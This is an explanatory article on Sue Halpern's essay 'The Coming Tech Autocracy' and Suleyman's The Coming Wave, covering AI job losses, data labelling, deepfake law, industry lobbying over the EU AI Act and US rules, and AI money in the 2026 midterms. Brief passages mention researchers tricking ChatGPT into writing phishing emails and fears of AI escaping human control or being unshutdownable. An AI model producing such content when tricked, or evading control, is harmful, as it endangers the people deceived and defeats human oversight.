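# Sue Halpern's "The Coming Tech Autocracy" and Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave

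## The essay and the four books it reviews

"The Coming Tech Autocracy" is an essay on artificial intelligence (AI) and political power by the American journalist Sue Halpern. The New York Review of Books published it in an issue dated 7 November 2024, two days after the US presidential election, but Halpern wrote it during the campaign. She reviews four recent books on AI and argues that technology companies and their investors are gaining so much money and political influence that they will set the terms of AI for everyone else.

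Halpern is a scholar in residence at Middlebury College in Vermont and covered technology for The New York Review of Books well before the current wave of AI products. Her contributor page there, *Sue Halpern*, lists essays on privacy (2018) and Facebook (2019), as well as "The Human Costs of AI" (2021). She also writes for The New Yorker. According to a short festival biography, Mountainfilm's *Sue Halpern*, she was a Rhodes scholar and has a doctorate from Oxford.

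The essay's title resembles that of *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book on the dangers of uncontained AI by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar. Halpern does not mention the book in the essay, and no review of it by her is known. Reviews by other writers include *AI's Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology.

### The four books

Most of the essay's reporting comes from *Code Dependent*, in which the journalist Madhumita Murgia follows people whose work or lives AI has changed. Halpern draws on it for her account of the workers who prepare data for AI and for several cases of automated judgement going wrong. Police in the Netherlands used an algorithm to identify children who might later commit a crime. Another algorithm steered more health care to white patients than to Black patients because it used what people had paid for care to measure how much care they needed.

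*Taming Silicon Valley*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the book closest to Halpern's position. Marcus does not expect tech companies, or governments that depend on campaign donations, to protect the public, so he lists demands for citizens to make. They include openness about how AI systems work, consent and payment when companies train AI on people's data, and legal liability for harm.

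*AI Needs You*, by Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at Google DeepMind, examines how societies argued over earlier transformative technologies and settled those arguments. Halpern likes the book but finds it perhaps too hopeful. She borrows Harding's phrase about AI as a "geopolitical battlefield" and adds that the race with China has become a pretext for developing AI without limits.

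Halpern uses *The Mind's Mirror*, by the MIT computer scientist Daniela Rus with Gregory Mone, mostly as a foil. She calls its outlook "largely sunny" and disputes what Rus says about jobs. But she also relies on Rus for evidence, such as a 2023 projection that moving Google's search engine to a large language model would push the company's electricity use towards Ireland's. Like Marcus, Rus suggests a federal agency for AI, so their books differ less on regulation than Halpern's tone might imply.

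### The argument, from donors to forecast

Halpern begins by explaining why several Silicon Valley investors who had shunned Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020 backed him in 2024. She attributes their support to the Republican platform, which offered friendlier treatment of cryptocurrency and repeal of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. She contrasts the donors' wishes with two polls by the research firm Ipsos. In one, more than 70 per cent of Americans favoured standards to test the safety of AI, and in the other, 83 per cent did not trust the companies to develop it responsibly.

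She then turns to the technology. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or computer code on request, whereas older AI mostly sorted, scored or predicted. Developers train a large language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text until it can continue a passage with words that are likely to follow. Users then direct it in ordinary language. Halpern wrote in *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023), a New Yorker article, that chatbots "string together words statistically". This helps explain how a fluent answer can contain invented facts.

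In the long middle of the essay, Halpern lists present harms, including false information, the use of copyrighted work without consent, lost jobs, deepfakes, biased decisions, and heavy use of energy and water. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, had said that governments should not regulate AI until they saw "meaningful harm", and Halpern uses the list to reply that the harm is already here. All of the harms she lists come from people and companies using AI. Her concern in the 2024 essay is the public's control over companies, and she does not discuss the possibility that an AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody could stop it. She knew of that worry, since in the New Yorker article she had quoted a March 2023 open letter that raised it.

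In Halpern's account, those companies resist binding law and instead offer voluntary safety promises that no authority can enforce. She also accuses the industry of regulatory capture, which means gaining enough influence over regulators that the rules serve the industry. She cites a Politico report that an organisation backed by Silicon Valley billionaires was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of capture, because Halpern points to no rule that the fellows changed, and she herself writes "if they succeed".

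Halpern also expects little from government. More than 120 AI bills were before Congress, and she thought most would not pass. In June 2024 the Supreme Court had overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which US courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. That made it easier for judges to overrule any new AI agency. Halpern therefore looks at proposals that depend less on the federal government, such as an international body for AI and a licence for AI engineers. She finds the licence the most intriguing but considers them all aspirational.

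The essay closes with a forecast. Halpern writes that the ultimate goal of a Republican administration's technology funders is, "it seems", a "post-democracy world" in which they decide for everyone. She also argues that if the companies set the terms of AI now, they will gather enough money and power for that world to arrive "by default", whether or not the funders intend it.

### Does AI replace tasks or jobs?

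Halpern writes that Goldman Sachs estimates AI will cause 300 million jobs worldwide to be "lost or degraded". The bank's economists made a weaker claim. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They started from a database of the tasks in more than 900 US occupations, classed 13 of 39 kinds of work activity as open to AI, and assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. They then added up the share of each occupation's workload that met those conditions and extended the result to other countries.

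"Equivalent" here means that if AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as one full-time job, even if all four people stay employed. Hatzius and colleagues estimated replacement separately. Assuming for illustration that AI replaces a job once it can do at least half the work, they estimated that it would replace 7 per cent of US employment, assist another 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. When Halpern writes "lost or degraded", she turns a measure of exposed work into a prediction about jobs. She went further in her New Yorker article, writing that AI was set to "replace" all 300 million.

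Halpern disagrees with Rus over the same distinction. Rus writes that AI automates tasks, not jobs, "and not every task, either". Halpern calls this a "semantic feint", since "tasks are what jobs are made of". Her example is Olivia Lipkin, a 25-year-old copywriter at a San Francisco start-up, who told The Washington Post that her assignments dwindled after ChatGPT came out. Lipkin's managers later cut her job because the chatbot cost less.

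Both can be right. Suppose ten copywriters share a workload and AI takes over 40 per cent of it. If the company wants the same amount of copy as before, six people can do the remaining work, and four jobs are lost even though AI cannot do any of them from start to finish. If copy becomes so cheap that the company orders two-thirds more of it, all ten still have a full day's work. Rus correctly describes what the software does, but her sentence doesn't cover what happens to the jobs, which depends on demand and on the employer.

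Halpern's figure for actual losses was nearly 4,000 US jobs in May 2023. It comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies the layoffs employers announce and the reasons they give. Shin's *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (2023) gives the exact figure as 3,900 and reports that this was the first month in which the firm listed AI as a reason. Employers announced 80,089 cuts in total that month, according to the firm's *May 2023 Layoffs Jump on Tech, Retail, Auto* (2023), so AI was the stated reason for about one in twenty, all of them in the technology sector.

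Halpern said the trend had "only just begun to gather steam", and she was right, according to the firm's data. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the data. That was 160 per cent more than in the same months of 2025, which implies roughly 55,000 then. Employers outside technology have also begun to cite AI, including insurers and makers of consumer goods in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

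Across the wider labour market, announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41 per cent over the same eleven months, to 692,510, as Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report*. Unemployment was 4 per cent in November, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). AI accounts for a growing share of layoffs, but the total is falling, and AI has not so far produced mass unemployment.

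Such counts can be too high or too low. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or may cut staff to pay for AI that does not yet do their work. Layoff announcements also leave out vacancies that companies never fill. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, makes that point about a separate Goldman tally of 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. He also reports the bank's model-based estimate, as of June, of a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Employment is weak in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, roughly the area where Lipkin worked. Young people seem to bear much of the effect. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites a Stanford study that found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations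 was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

A recession may change how the dispute looks in a few years. In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, who had worked on the 300 million estimate, forecast that AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers, compared with 6 to 7 per cent in his August 2025 estimate. Lichtenberg (2026) reports Briggs's reasoning in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Companies tend to automate when the economy slows, so the share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in past expansions and dropped in recessions. Across 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage-point rise in national unemployment. Generative AI has not yet been through a US recession, but if that pattern holds, Rus's account will fit periods of growth and Halpern's will fit downturns.

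Over decades, the record supports Rus. About 60 per cent of today's workers work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research by the economist David Autor that Goldman Sachs cites in its summary of the 2023 report. But workers who lose their jobs now are taking about five weeks longer to find a new one, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, and the effect is worst for those aged 35 and over.

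### Data workers and deepfakes

Halpern also uses "degraded" to describe working conditions. Murgia met displaced Syrian doctors who were teaching AI to recognise prostate cancer, graduates in Venezuela who labelled clothes for shopping sites, and young Kenyans who spent their days marking objects in photographs for self-driving cars. Such labelling gives an AI system the examples it learns from. At another site in Kenya, subcontracted workers for Meta watched footage of dismemberment, child abuse and suicide so that the company could filter it out. Many had nightmares for months or years, and some took antidepressants. Some contracts bar such workers from discussing the job even with their families and absolve the technology companies of responsibility for their mental health.

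Murgia's interviews show that this work exists and how it affects some of the people who do it. They are not enough to tell how common the worst conditions are, and the contracts make that harder to find out. Halpern also claims that the labellers are training their own replacements, but this is a prediction, and she gives no figures for it.

Deepfakes are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people. Halpern writes that 98 per cent of the deepfakes found online in 2023 were pornographic, and that 99 per cent of those depicted women. She names no original source for either figure. Both percentages describe the content of the deepfakes found, so they don't measure how many women have been targeted.

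Halpern wrote that victims mostly had no recourse in US courts. Thirteen states had laws against sexually explicit deepfakes, but no federal law prohibited "the creation or consumption of nonconsensual pornography" unless it involved children. That partly changed months later, in May 2025, when President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which the House had passed 409 to 2. The act makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable adult without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

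Her general point about recourse is therefore out of date, but her exact wording is still accurate. The Act covers publishing such images, but not making or viewing those of adults. It also gives victims no right to sue.

The Take It Down Act did not amend Section 230, the US provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Halpern warned that Section 230 "may also provide cover" for companies whose AI tools people use to make the images. She was right to say "may", because the provision protects a company from liability for material that somebody else provides, and a company whose model generated the picture has arguably helped to make it.

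## Company leaders who warn about AI: Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. In her 2023 New Yorker article, Halpern responded to a warning about the future by saying that the harm had already begun. In her 2024 essay in The New York Review of Books, she compares what a company leader says about regulation with what he does when a law is proposed.

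The warning in the New Yorker article comes from an open letter of March 2023, in which more than a thousand technologists, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked companies to stop work on their most advanced AI for six months to allow time for regulation. They asked whether machines should spread propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, and perhaps one day outsmart and replace people, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. "These were not theoretical concerns," Halpern writes. Her evidence is that IBM researchers needed only five minutes to trick ChatGPT into writing persuasive phishing emails, that others had used generative AI to write malware, and that Goldman Sachs expected large job losses. This supports the concerns about deception and jobs, but she offers no evidence on machines replacing people or escaping their control.

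### Altman's testimony and his threat to leave Europe

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is Halpern's main example of a leader whose words and conduct differ. On 16 May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical" as models grow more powerful. NPR's *Congress ponders regulation of powerful emergent A.I. platforms* notes that businesses seldom ask Congress for regulation. Altman proposed requiring companies to get licences and test their models before release, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*.

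Eight days later Altman was in London, talking about the EU AI Act, then still a draft. The European Union's law on AI imposes stricter duties on riskier uses and models. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He called the law "not inherently flawed" and objected mainly to its "high risk" category, which carried heavy safety duties and might have included ChatGPT.

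Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, answered that the rules "cannot be bargained". On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). Halpern calls the threat "a billboard-size announcement" of the companies' power. The threat is poor evidence of that power, because Altman backed down within two days and Breton did not.

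OpenAI's quieter lobbying is better evidence. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) is based on documents that Time magazine obtained from the European Commission. Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not itself a high-risk system, although customers might put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI wanted lawmakers to scrap an amendment that would have classed systems as high risk if their text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

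The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI had sought. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Microsoft and Google had pressed for similar changes, so the documents don't show how much difference OpenAI made. They also don't prove that Altman was insincere in the Senate, since a person can want licences for very powerful future models and still think that GPT-3 does not belong in the high-risk class. But Altman asked for regulation in the United States, where no pending bill matched his request, while his company worked to lighten the one draft law that would have put duties on its existing products. Halpern doesn't mention these documents,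 though they support her case against him better than the threat does.

### The 100 million euros and the EU AI Act

Halpern writes that lobbyists for OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other companies spent more than 100 million euros in a single year trying to make the EU's rules voluntary, but she names no source. The figure fits *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), in which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory put the tech industry's annual lobbying spending at 113 million euros. That total covers lobbying by 651 companies and business associations on all of the EU's digital policies, including its laws on online platforms and digital markets.

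The figure is therefore much too high for the AI Act alone. Companies declare their yearly spending as a range and don't break it down by law, so nobody can work out the Act's share from these declarations. For the whole industry, the figure is probably too low, because the group mostly counted the bottom of each range. By 2025, spending had grown to 151 million euros, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Euronews (2025) reports that Meta spent the most, at 10 million euros.

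Records of meetings provide more information about the Act itself. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 of them with industry and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. These counts measure access but don't show whether the meetings changed politicians' minds.

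Halpern claims that the companies wanted voluntary rules, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, told the group that Microsoft staff had urged exactly that. More often, the companies tried to shift the binding duties to someone else. Microsoft told the Commission to regulate the risk of the applications and not the technology. Under that approach, a firm that built a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model would have to meet the legal requirements, and OpenAI would not. The investor Marc Andreessen makes a similar argument in the United States, that rules for the technology itself would amount to "regulating math". Halpern calls his version "bizarre".

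Halpern also gets the order of events wrong. She writes that Altman made his threat when the lobbying "didn't work", but he made it in the middle of the campaign, which partly worked. The Parliament dropped the idea of treating every general-purpose system as high risk and proposed lighter duties for "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many uses. France, Germany and Italy then resisted even these duties.

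The companies won a narrower law, but the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is still binding. It requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Corporate Europe Observatory was therefore premature when it wrote of "an act with no teeth left" in November 2023.

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to fine their makers from August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were also due to apply in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) went through the package article by article and argued that it reflected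 the large tech companies' lobbying. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology laws at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the companies themselves influenced the package.

### The argument of The Coming Wave

Suleyman's warning goes further than Altman's. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar start by observing that almost every important technology, from the plough to the phone, became cheaper and easier to use, and then spread widely. As a technology spreads, its makers lose control over what people do with it. Thomas Edison intended his phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most people just wanted to play music. In the extract containing this example (Rowe, 2025, in *FROM THE PAGE*), Suleyman also defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage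 of its development or use.

Suleyman then argues that AI and synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things, will be unusually hard to contain. He gives four reasons:

- They have so many uses that a government can't easily block the harmful ones and keep the rest.
- They improve very quickly.
- They allow a few people to do damage on a scale that once took an army.
- They can increasingly operate without human direction.

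Suleyman's most alarming example comes from a seminar shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic. A professor explained that a machine for making DNA cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and could fit on a bench in a garage. The professor said that one person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people".

Suleyman thinks nobody has enough reason to stop developing these technologies. Companies want the profits, states fear falling behind their rivals, and scientists share their results openly. This leads to what he calls the dilemma. If the technologies spread freely, somebody will eventually use them to cause a catastrophe, but governments that try to prevent this may end up watching everyone all the time. He argues that doing without the technologies is dangerous too, because stagnant societies tend to collapse. He hopes for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and surveillance, but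 he expects misinformation, lost jobs and new kinds of violence to weaken the states that would have to keep to it.

The history is better evidence that containment is difficult than that it is impossible. Advanced AI is also easier to contain than a cheap DNA machine in one respect. Training the most powerful models takes specialised chips that depend on US technology, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre told NPR, so the United States can refuse to supply them. This leverage may not last, but Suleyman himself wants to use such controls to gain time.

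His plan has ten steps, which Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs summarise in their review for Issues in Science and Technology.

| Step | What Suleyman wants | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety research | An "Apollo program" for AI and biological safety | Researchers and their funders |
| 2. Audits | Proof that safety measures work as intended | Companies and those who inspect them |
| 3. Delay | Slower development, perhaps through export controls | Governments |
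| 4. Critics as makers | Critics who help to build the technology | Critics |
| 5. Business | Companies that combine profit with a wider purpose | Owners and managers |
| 6. The state | Governments that set standards and build technology themselves | National governments |
| 7. Treaties | Shared limits, comparable to those on nuclear weapons | Governments acting together |
| 8. Culture | Real commitment to containment in the laboratories | Scientists and engineers |
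| 9. Movements | Popular support for containment | The public |
| 10. Coherence | Measures that reinforce each other | All of the above |

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers tended to prefer Suleyman's account of the problem to his plan for solving it. In *The Coming Wave*, a review for the US military journal Joint Force Quarterly, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) call Suleyman "spot on" about the containment problem but doubt his reliance on the nation-state, because containment requires cooperation between states that compete with each other. On the forum LessWrong, *Book review* gives the book four stars for seriously trying to convince ordinary readers that big changes are close. It calls the advice "too ordinary" for the danger and criticizes Suleyman for spending just one sentence on avoiding AI that acts autonomously or improves itself.

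Mitcham and Fuchs are harsher and call many of the proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". They think making AI safe internationally is more like ending poverty than like the Apollo programme, which had a daunting but clear goal. They also ask what body could detect and stop dangerous work anywhere in the world. Suleyman admits that the "we" who should carry out his plan does not yet exist and proposes to build it. But his own account of the incentives explains why few companies or countries would slow down first, since those that did so alone would lose ground to their rivals.

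In *Trapped in the AI echo chamber*, a review for the New Statesman, Will Dunn (2023) finds the risks that Suleyman picks out convincing but questions the industry's motives. He writes that the industry's fear "may be genuine, but it is also financially useful", and points out that Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, gained $34 billion in market value on the day of Altman's Senate hearing. One day's trading proves little about a company then worth more than $2 trillion. Dunn's stronger point is that companies that describe a crisis and present themselves as the only ones able to solve it can set the terms of their own regulation. Halpern's essay, published a year later, ends with much the same worry.

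The paperback of *The Coming Wave* includes, among its praise, a line from Dunn's review saying that politicians should listen to people such as Suleyman. The publisher cut the rest of the sentence, where Dunn wrote that politicians "should ask if those warnings could serve more than one purpose".

### Suleyman's words and conduct

When the book came out in September 2023, Suleyman was running Inflection AI, a chatbot company he had co-founded the year before. That October he told The Economic Club of New York (2023) that he was "very worried" about misuse of AI. He also predicted that within five years companies would train models with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4.

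In March 2024 Suleyman moved to Microsoft to run its new consumer AI division, Microsoft AI, and took much of Inflection's staff with him. In November 2025 he announced a team there to develop "humanist superintelligence", his term for very capable AI that stays under human control.

Halpern does not discuss Suleyman, but her test of Altman can also be applied to him. One objection is that he builds what he warns about. He argues in the book that stepping away is not an option and that worried people should help build the technology. His career is consistent with that argument, but this part of his plan requires no sacrifice from him because it recommends what he was already doing.

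Audits are a harder test because they would limit a company's freedom. During the negotiations over the EU AI Act in 2023, Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models. It also wanted to exempt models that companies had not put on the market, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Both requests conflict with Suleyman's plan, which calls for audits and for control at every stage of development. He had not yet joined Microsoft, so the lobbying does not count against him personally, but it would count in his favour if Microsoft supported binding outside checks now.

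The November 2025 announcement does not go that far. Keeping AI under human control is close to containment, but Microsoft set this aim for itself and can change it. By Halpern's standard, the aim is still words rather than conduct. That would change if Microsoft let outsiders check whether people can control its models and shut them down.

Altman and Suleyman could profit from their warnings and still be sincere and right. Whether someone could make a deadly virus in a garage depends on biology and equipment, which other people can investigate without trusting Suleyman. He admits that he is "biased" on whether AI matters. He also says that a few years after founding DeepMind, he told about a dozen leading founders and executives that AI could destroy jobs and concentrate power, and that "the pitchforks are coming" for people like them, but that they brushed the warning aside. If he remembers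 the meeting accurately, his warnings did not begin as marketing.

Company leaders' self-interest matters more when they propose remedies than when they warn of danger, because they are then also negotiating over their own companies' costs. The licences that Altman proposed to the Senate might make the public safer, but they might also protect OpenAI from start-ups that could not afford to qualify.

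The one real link between Halpern and Suleyman is the political scientist Ian Bremmer. Halpern quotes his 2023 TED Talk, in which he called the "technology titans" "increasingly the most powerful people on the planet" and asked whether they would act accountably. That same year, Bremmer endorsed *The Coming Wave* and wrote "The AI Power Paradox" with Suleyman for Foreign Affairs. They argued that technology companies now hold a kind of power that used to belong to states, so governments must include them when making rules for AI. Halpern uses Bremmer's account of that power to support her argument, but giving the companies a role in making the rules is close to what she fears.

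## Industry influence in Washington and the forecast of a "post-democracy world"

Halpern's fear that companies will end up writing their own rules rests mainly on events in the United States. She begins with the Republican platform's promises on cryptocurrency and on Biden's AI order. According to the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, Trump wrote these promises himself.

Horowitz and his business partner, Marc Andreessen, stood to gain from both promises. They describe themselves as the biggest crypto investors in the world, and their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, held two AI funds worth billions. Andreessen spent $5.5 million to help elect Trump, according to The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*.

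Halpern treats this as a transaction. The investors' interest is clear, but it doesn't show whether they obtained the promises or backed a candidate who already agreed with them. In a footnote, she adds that Horowitz and his wife also planned a significant contribution to Kamala Harris, whom he considers a friend. Better evidence of influence came after the election. According to The New Republic, Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that Andreessen Horowitz was "the first outside call" for senior White House officials considering moves that could affect AI companies.

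### China and the polls

Trump told Andreessen and Horowitz that AI was "very scary" but that "we absolutely have to win, because if we don't win, then China wins". Halpern considers this a pretext. Investors can use it as a pretext even if governments are really worried about China, and she does not discuss what would happen if China did lead. Trump's argument is weakest when it moves from the need to win to the case against regulation. A safety test that delays a model by a few weeks would barely reduce the United States' lead, while a ban on training large models could eliminate it, so the argument is much stronger against some rules than others.

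Halpern contrasts the donors' wishes with two Ipsos polls. Her 83 per cent figure for distrust of the companies appears to come from Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023), which also found that most Americans did not trust the federal government to regulate AI.

The level of distrust depends heavily on the question. In the same month, Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* found that 48 per cent of people trusted tech companies to keep their commitments on responsible AI, while 42 per cent did not. But 71 per cent wanted Congress to turn those commitments into law, about the same share as favoured safety standards in Halpern's other poll. Support for binding rules is therefore more consistent across the polls than distrust, and Halpern's argument depends on that support. She concludes that public concern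 is "no match for corporate dollars", a claim the 2026 elections later tested.

### The evidence of capture

Halpern's main example of regulatory capture is the AI fellows paid by Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy paid them through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found Horizon fellows in the offices of three senators who were leading work on AI legislation. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a $30 million grant.

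Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it was "misguided" to think financial interests motivated it. Horizon said the programme did not pursue particular policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

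Halpern doesn't mention that critics complained to Politico that the network was steering Congress towards catastrophic risks and licences for advanced AI, and away from bias, misinformation and copyright. Andreessen, by contrast, wanted deregulation. Licensing could still be regulatory capture if it protected the leading companies, as the AI researcher Deborah Raji feared. Open Philanthropy answered that such rules would burden the largest companies most. Among the companies, Altman had asked for licences, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

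A lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz among its members, fits Halpern's argument better. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* quotes Politico's account of how Representative Ted Lieu went from being "freaked out" by advanced AI to doubting that Congress needed to act. The lobbyists opposed the rules he had once called for, though this does not prove that they changed his mind. Shaw (2026) reports that fundraising consultants for Democratic Senate campaigns also run a nonprofit, partly funded by Google and Amazon, that introduces AI companies to the congressional staff who oversee them.

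Microsoft's Michael Schwarz advised waiting for "meaningful harm" before regulating. The advantage of waiting is that lawmakers who have seen a harm can write a rule that fits it. But waiting works badly when the harm is permanent or falls on people who have little means of reporting it, such as a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects without explanation.

Andreessen also has a point about regulating only applications, because the same model can draft a sales letter or a fraudulent email, and the harm comes from how it is used. But thousands of businesses may build on one model, and a law that covered only applications would make them responsible for the model's safety. Few of them can test it for dangerous abilities or fix a fault in it, while its developer can do both.

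### What the forecast says

Halpern's only direct evidence that a Republican administration's funders want a "post-democracy world" is a footnote about Elon Musk, who amplified a post calling for "a Republic of high status males". One post by one donor is weak evidence of what the others want. But her argument that "so much money and so much power" will bring about such a world "by default" does not depend on what they want. Later events can test three parts of it: whether the administration and its funders set policy, whether their money wins elections, and whether their wealth grows enough to give them lasting power.

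### Policy since January 2025

Halpern was right about the Biden order, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told agencies to review the actions they had taken under it and undo them where necessary.

The industry has had less success with pre-emption, federal action that blocks or overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration has to persuade a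 court or Congress to do so.

Meanwhile, California in September 2025 and New York that December passed laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents. Companies did not prevent regulation, but both laws, like the EU AI Act, require less of them than earlier proposals would have. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had opposed it. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had her state's bill narrowed before she signed it.

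Proposals to pre-empt state AI laws returned in 2026, paired with federal requirements for AI companies. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft House bill that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further, combining pre-emption with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

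Neither draft had become law by early December 2026, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still describes a "patchwork" of state rules. The companies got what a president could give them alone, but not what needed votes in Congress. The lack of a federal law is nevertheless the part of the policy record that best fits the words "by default", because it leaves the companies to make most decisions about powerful models themselves, and no one has to win a vote for that to continue.

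### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending on the midterms. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's purpose as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

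Public First supports stronger safeguards, and its main backer is Anthropic, which pledged $20 million in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the network's nonprofit arm from spending its money on elections. If that condition applied to this pledge, Bloomberg's headline is misleading. Such a condition has limited effect, though, because a gift that pays for other work frees money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five of its staff also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, which adds that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business.

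The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI law and ran for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. So Leading the Future helped defeat an opponent but didn't get a friendlier candidate. Its record in the general election was also poor.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
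| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
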